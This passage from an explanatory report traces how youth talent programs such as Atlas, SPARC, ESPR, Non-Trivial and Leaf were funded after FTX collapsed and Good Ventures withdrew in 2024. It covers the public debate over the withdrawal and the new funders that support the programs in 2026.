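Atlas did not have to raise this money itself. Effective Ventures said it had already secured the funds for the settlement and that none of its projects would have to contribute, and another participant wrote that Atlas would have no shortfall. Effective Ventures did not say who was covering the cost, but Habryka, who runs Lightcone, guessed that it was Open Philanthropy. The Future Fund had listed $5 million for Atlas, twice the amount in the filing, so the other half either reached Atlas another way or never arrived.

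The collapse therefore hurt Atlas mainly by removing a donor it had expected to rely on in later years. Open Philanthropy, the remaining donor, also became more careful. It paused most new longtermist commitments for a time, according to Longterm Wiki's *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, which summarizes the announcement that the pause was over. Open Philanthropy still recommended two more grants for Atlas, though it may have promised the first before FTX failed.

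### Why did Atlas close?

Jonas Vollmer gave three reasons for closing the Atlas Fellowship in a November 2023 letter. He had wanted to expand the program to hundreds of students a year, but thought donors were now unlikely to pay for that. The program had helped talented students take on ambitious projects, but less than he had hoped. He and other staff also believed that, because AI was advancing so quickly, they would do more good by working on AI safety themselves.

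The first reason is about growth. Vollmer did not write that Atlas had run out of money. A donor might have paid for another summer with 90 students, but Atlas would have had to cut its costs to be affordable at that size.

On the second reason, Vollmer mentioned a "thorough evaluation of our program impacts" but gave no results. The admission is still informative, because founders rarely tell parents and donors that they are disappointed with a program.

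The third reason is a problem for any talent search aimed at AI safety. A Fellow who was 15 in 2023 would normally finish a first degree in about 2030. Someone who expects the most important years of AI development to come before then will think it better to do the work than to find a teenager who might do it later. So people who want more AI safety researchers because they expect those years to come soon may stop looking for young ones for the same reason. This expectation would also have given funders a reason to withdraw, although Good Ventures did not cite it.

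Vollmer did not rank his reasons, and they reinforce one another. Modest results are easier to accept in a program that can grow, and a founder has less reason to change careers if the program is promising. He did not mention the arguments about the $50,000 scholarships or recruiting minors.

### What did Good Ventures decide?

On June 14, 2024, Good Ventures announced that it would leave "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its annual giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It also planned not to enter new causes in the near future. It had already told the affected grantees and stressed that the decision did not reflect the value of their work.

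Good Ventures said the decision was its own and not that of Open Philanthropy's staff. The staff had been trying to expand youth programs of this kind. In 2021 they published *Programs that engage with promising young people*, a call for proposals for camps, scholarships and other programs for people aged 15 to 25. They named SPARC and ESPR as examples and wrote that there was "room for many more". They especially wanted programs that could reach between hundreds and tens of thousands of people a year, close to what Atlas later tried to become. Open Philanthropy still listed a call for projects "engaging young people" on its website in May 2024, a month before the announcement.

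Good Ventures did not publish a list of what it would stop funding. The best public account of the AI-related part is Benjamin Todd's *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety*. Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, had just helped recommend grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder of AI safety work. He put SPARC, LessWrong, Lightcone, CFAR and MIRI under "the rationality community", and Non-Trivial under "high school outreach". These were his own categories, so Good Ventures may have divided the field differently.

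The grants that followed support his account. In August 2024, as SPARC's two-year grant from 2022 was due to run out, Open Philanthropy recommended a last $180,000 for the camp's operations. This was about half of what SPARC had been getting each year, but enough to pay for at least one more summer at the camp's present cost. Non-Trivial received its two-year exit grant in April 2025. Todd did not mention ESPR, and there seems to be no public explanation of how Open Philanthropy's support for that camp ended.

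Other donors could not easily make up the difference. According to Todd, Good Ventures provided more than half of all philanthropic money for AI safety, and he guessed that organizations in the abandoned categories could apply for only about a quarter of the total. He estimated that, in the Survival and Flourishing Fund round he worked on, these organizations had to meet a standard 1.5 to 3 times as high as other applicants. The fund had planned to give between $5 million and $15 million in that round and gave more than $19 million, but funding gaps remained. Todd put Non-Trivial's gap at $1 million.

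### Why these programs?

Good Ventures' official reason for withdrawing was limited attention. It had added many new causes within a couple of years, and each took more of its leaders' time than it had expected. It wanted to concentrate on causes that those leaders believed in more strongly and had the energy to follow. In the online discussion of the announcement, Dustin Moskovitz wrote that money had come to feel almost unlimited, and that he and his colleagues had treated everything else a funder needs as unlimited too.

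A related decision gives this explanation some support. Open Philanthropy planned to move its funding for university effective altruism groups elsewhere, partly because the work was "especially energy-intensive" to do well. It said the move fit Good Ventures' wish for fewer strategies, although Good Ventures had not made the decision.

But a shortage of time does not explain the withdrawal from SPARC very well. Open Philanthropy had made the camp only three grants in the eight years before the exit grant, and a foundation does not need to think often about a ten-day camp for 30 teenagers. A participant in the discussion had similar doubts about research on digital minds, which asks whether AI systems could have experiences that matter morally, and questioned why it would take up more of a funder's attention than technical AI safety.

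Moskovitz's answers suggest that by attention he meant the strain of explaining and defending his grantees, whose actions he felt responsible for, as well as the hours spent on proposals. He said the cuts fell where "low conviction" coincided with the "highest pain potential". In other words, he cut grants that he thought were probably good but didn't believe in strongly enough to put up with the trouble they might cause.

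#### Moskovitz and the rationality community

The rationality community had caused Moskovitz much of this trouble. Its members try to judge ideas separately from the people who hold them, a habit they call decoupling. Moskovitz thought that in practice this made room for people with extreme opinions, and he did not want to learn that he had funded a platform for someone he loathed. "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore," he wrote, even if supporting it seemed to do more good than harm.

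He had first tried to make narrower cuts, but gave up because he could not tell from the proposals which grants he would later regret. This may be why SPARC, a small summer camp, lost its funding without having done anything to offend him. SPARC had grown out of CFAR and shared staff and friends with the rest of the community, so a cut based on community ties was likely to include it.

Moskovitz had suggested giving money to an independent organization and letting it choose the grantees, but his team persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible. Many people in San Francisco had already blamed him for supporting a controversial district attorney, although his only connection was a 2019 grant for unrelated work by a group that later backed the attorney.

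FTX's collapse made Moskovitz's position more uncomfortable. While the Future Fund existed, he felt that the number of large donors was growing. Once it was gone, he became "quite fixated" on the lack of them. A donor who pays for most of a field is likely to be blamed for whatever the field does, and Moskovitz complained that people also blamed him for what he declined to fund. He hoped that some of the work he was ceasing to fund would attract donors who believed in it more than he did.

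#### Habryka's explanation

Habryka thought that Moskovitz and Cari Tuna did not value some of this work, and that "limited capacity" was a polite way to say so. He also thought they were avoiding projects that might damage their reputations or seem strange to outsiders. In a later podcast interview, he dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024. He said that a project then had to be obviously safe for the funder's reputation, because Open Philanthropy's staff had little opportunity to argue for exceptions. Open Philanthropy declined an invitation to record its own episode but sent a written response.

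Moskovitz at first replied that Habryka was "basically right" about reputation and strangeness, and that the harm affected the whole movement, not only himself and Tuna. He withdrew this when readers took it to mean that he cared only about publicity. He wrote that his political influence, energy to defend decisions and tolerance for stress were also limited, and that he wanted other donors to share those burdens.

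Outside observers interpreted Moskovitz's remarks in different ways. One commenter in the EA Forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures* believed that he disliked the rationalist "brand" because it attracted people on the political right. Another observer thought his objection was moral, and that he did not want to support views he considered wrong, whatever the public thought of them.

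Despite the tone of their argument, Habryka and Moskovitz both thought that these grants had burdened Moskovitz in ways beyond the money, and both knew that he was leaving useful work unfunded to avoid that burden. They disagreed about how much of it was reputational. Moskovitz knows his own motives best, but he had reason to present them favorably. Habryka had dealt with Open Philanthropy for years as a grantee, but he was guessing at another person's reasons, and Lightcone had just lost its funding. On the available evidence, SPARC most likely lost its grant because Moskovitz wanted to stop answering for the rationality community. This is an inference, because neither man mentioned SPARC in the discussion.

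### Did criticism about recruiting minors play a part?

No known source shows that criticism about recruiting minors caused Good Ventures to withdraw.

The timing also counts against it as the main cause. In its 2021 call for proposals, Open Philanthropy had already described programs for young people as a "sensitive area" that could do harm by exposing them to bad experiences, and it referred applicants to a team at the Centre for Effective Altruism for advice. It kept funding such programs for three more years, and made its last grant to Atlas in April 2023, two months after the EA Forum dispute about the fellowship.

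Still, the explanation that fits SPARC does not fit Non-Trivial, which teaches research skills online and is not part of the rationality community in the way that SPARC is. If Todd's categories are accurate, the age of the students must have mattered somehow, since he listed outreach at high schools among the areas that Good Ventures had left but did not list outreach at universities. There are several possible reasons:

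- Angry parents or unfriendly journalists could make a program for minors a bigger source of "pain" than its small budget would suggest.
- School students take longer than university students to start useful work.
- The evidence that such programs change careers is thin, so a donor could easily lack conviction about them.
- Moskovitz or Tuna may have thought that recruiting people so young was wrong.

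Good Ventures has not said which of these, if any, it had in mind. We can infer little from its silence about minors, because Moskovitz chose not to explain particular decisions. He wrote that in these debates "additional information is used as additional attack surface area", and that he would rather be less clear than give critics more to argue with.

### Has Coefficient Giving reopened the area?

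Good Ventures has reversed part of its decision. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures would again consider grants for work on digital minds. It would also consider a wider range of conservative AI policy groups and a few smaller areas, such as research on the long-run future, case by case. The announcement did not name the rationality community or high school outreach.

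Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has replaced the 2021 call for proposals with two others. *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* covers projects that help "new talent" enter the field. Its examples are for law students, software engineers, economists and other people who have left school, and it does not mention high school students. *Funding for programs and events on global catastrophic risk, effective altruism* is open to programs for people "at any career stage". That could include a summer camp for high school students, and Coefficient Giving encourages anyone who is unsure to apply.

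A youth program may therefore apply, but there is no public sign that Good Ventures wants to fund one. The older call set a minimum age of 15 and named two high school camps as models for others to copy, but the new calls include nothing similar.

Another donor could also support these programs on Coefficient Giving's advice. Alexander Berger, the chief executive, said in the 2024 discussion that the organization was open to working in the abandoned areas if someone else would pay. Habryka doubted this would work, because staff who depend mainly on Good Ventures might still avoid recommending what it dislikes. By late 2025 Coefficient Giving was working with more outside donors, which makes the idea more realistic than when Berger suggested it. No donor has publicly begun funding the camps this way.

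### Who pays for the programs in 2026?

All the programs except Atlas have survived.

| | Main sources of money | Activity in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| **SPARC** | $120,000 from quantitative trading firms | Camp in California, July 22 to August 1, for about 30 students |
| **ESPR** | Carina Initiatives | Camp in Somerset, July 26 to August 5, for about 30 students |
| **PAIR** | Carina Initiatives | Camp in Somerset, August 22 to September 1 |
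| **Non-Trivial** | Carina Initiatives; Good Ventures' exit grant | 417 students finished the introductory program and 125 the fellowship |
| **Leaf** | Carina Initiatives; tuition from parents | 684 students earned certificates in online courses |

The dates for SPARC come from Borderless, and those for ESPR and PAIR from FABRIC.

**SPARC.** The trading firms' $120,000 would cover the whole camp at the organizers' lower cost estimate and 80% of it at the higher one. The organizers have not named the firms. They asked other donors on Manifund to fund student projects during and after the camp. SPARC has helped students run mathematics competitions at their colleges and organize retreats for programmers and writers. It has also helped foreign and poorer alumni apply to American universities. The organizers thought that if the camp ever stopped, it would most likely be because its instructors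 had moved on to other things, which they did not expect within the next few years.

That confidence is believable, because SPARC ran on this sort of budget before Open Philanthropy first funded it. It has mostly lost the money for paid staff and for extras such as alumni events.

ESPR says a "generous grant" from Carina Initiatives keeps ESPR and PAIR free, and it also offers travel scholarships. FABRIC does not publish the amount of the grant. It now runs fewer camps a year and has not said why. The grant may be smaller than Open Philanthropy's past funding, which would help explain the reduction, or the staff may have wanted to run fewer camps.

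**Non-Trivial and Leaf.** Non-Trivial has moved under the same charity as Leaf, which got disappointing results when it tested its own residential program. The two run separate programs but share a full-time leader, Jonah Boucher, and Peter McIntyre is now an adviser. Non-Trivial and Leaf's *Help us find and support the world's most talented* reports that Carina Initiatives has become their "anchor funder" for several years. Good Ventures' exit grant should last until about spring 2027.

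Non-Trivial now selects students in two steps. In early 2026, 3,823 people applied to its introductory research program, 532 got in and 417 finished. The summer fellowship then accepted 137 students from 26 countries, and 125 of them completed a project. Fellows received $21,000 in project grants, and the winners shared $42,000 in scholarships and $7,000 in special prizes.

The two programs together cost about $300,000, or roughly $550 per completed place, counting students who finished both as two places. SPARC costs at least six times as much per student, and Atlas cost about 140 times as much in its first year. The comparison favors Non-Trivial because its students stay at home, and an online course may also affect them less, as it did in the Cohodes trial.

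Non-Trivial and Leaf also report that no student used Non-Trivial's feedback forms or its anonymous reporting form to describe harm from the content, the ideology or other people. This is somewhat reassuring, though a teenager who had a bad time might not fill in a form.

The two organizations plan to take 1,600 students in their main programs over the next year, about twice as many as in 2026. Outreach to teenagers has kept growing despite Good Ventures' withdrawal, though it is now cheaper and more of it happens online.

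### How do the new funders' aims differ?

Carina Initiatives says it wants "a better math talent system" in the United States that brings more children "from more communities to the frontiers of science and technology". It wants schools and other programs to offer children who are keen on mathematics a demanding path in the subject from kindergarten onward. Its mission statement does not mention AI risk, effective altruism or the long-run future.

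Carina's other projects show the same interest. Ilana Walder-Biesanz joined Carina in the summer of 2023, at about the time she was starting National Math Stars, according to Olin College's *Alumna Founds Nonprofit Building Pipeline of Diverse Math Students*. The nonprofit supports mathematically gifted children for ten years, beginning as early as third grade. National Math Stars says that Carina and another fund led a $16.5 million commitment for its first three years. That is slightly more than Open Philanthropy gave SPARC, ESPR and Atlas over seven years.

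If an ESPR student became an excellent topologist, Carina would presumably consider that a success, because a gifted child would have reached the frontier of a science. Open Philanthropy would have been pleased for the student, but the result would have done little to reduce catastrophic risks, which was the purpose of the budget that funded the camp. Carina's funding also succeeds if the camp only helps students go further in a direction they had already chosen. There is better evidence that programs can do this than that they can redirect a career.

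Carina's mission does not fully explain why it funds ESPR. The program takes place in England, its organizers work from Prague, and its students come from all over the world, so it does little for the American school system. Most of its students are also not "hidden" talent, since many have already done well in competitions. Carina may have a wider interest in gifted students than it says in its short public statement.

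The trading firms have not published their reasons for sponsoring SPARC, though recruitment is the obvious one. Some firms also try to attract young mathematicians directly. In 2025 Jane Street, which nobody has identified as a SPARC sponsor, ran a free five-week mathematics and programming academy for people who had just left high school. The academy was for students who had faced barriers to advanced classes, and each received a $5,000 scholarship. Applicants had to be authorized to work in the United States, which suggests that the firm had later employment in mind as well as education.

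Parents are a third kind of funder, new to these programs. They paid Leaf $104,000 for its two rounds of courses in 2026, which left about $29,000 after direct costs. Tuition depends on what a family can afford, and in the winter round about 40% of students asked for free places and got them. A program that needs parents' money has to give them something they value, and many will value university admission more than preventing a catastrophe. Parents are also better placed than a foundation to notice if a course upsets their child.

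The change of funders has altered the programs' aims much less. SPARC still teaches AI safety, and PAIR is mainly about AI. Non-Trivial and Leaf still count leading students toward effective altruism and AI safety as part of their success. They say they referred alumni to "high impact organizations" more than 1,500 times in 2026. A question on their application forms also led to over 15,000 newsletter subscriptions for six such organizations, including 80,000 Hours. Of the roughly 500 recent alumni they have traced, more than 40 (about 8%) have had a role at an effective altruist or AI safety organization, including university student societies. Nobody knows how many would have found these organizations without the programs.

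Carina funds programs whose staff share some of the goals Open Philanthropy had. A family that looks up the main donor to ESPR or Non-Trivial today will find a foundation devoted to mathematics. They will learn even less about the staff's interest in AI risk than a family that looked up Open Philanthropy in 2022, so the staff would have to tell them about it.

ESPR, PAIR, Non-Trivial and Leaf also still depend heavily on a single donor, Carina. If it changed its priorities, they would all have to look for a replacement at the same time. Leaf could cover part of its costs with tuition, but ESPR and PAIR are free to attend, and a residential camp costs far more per student than an online course.
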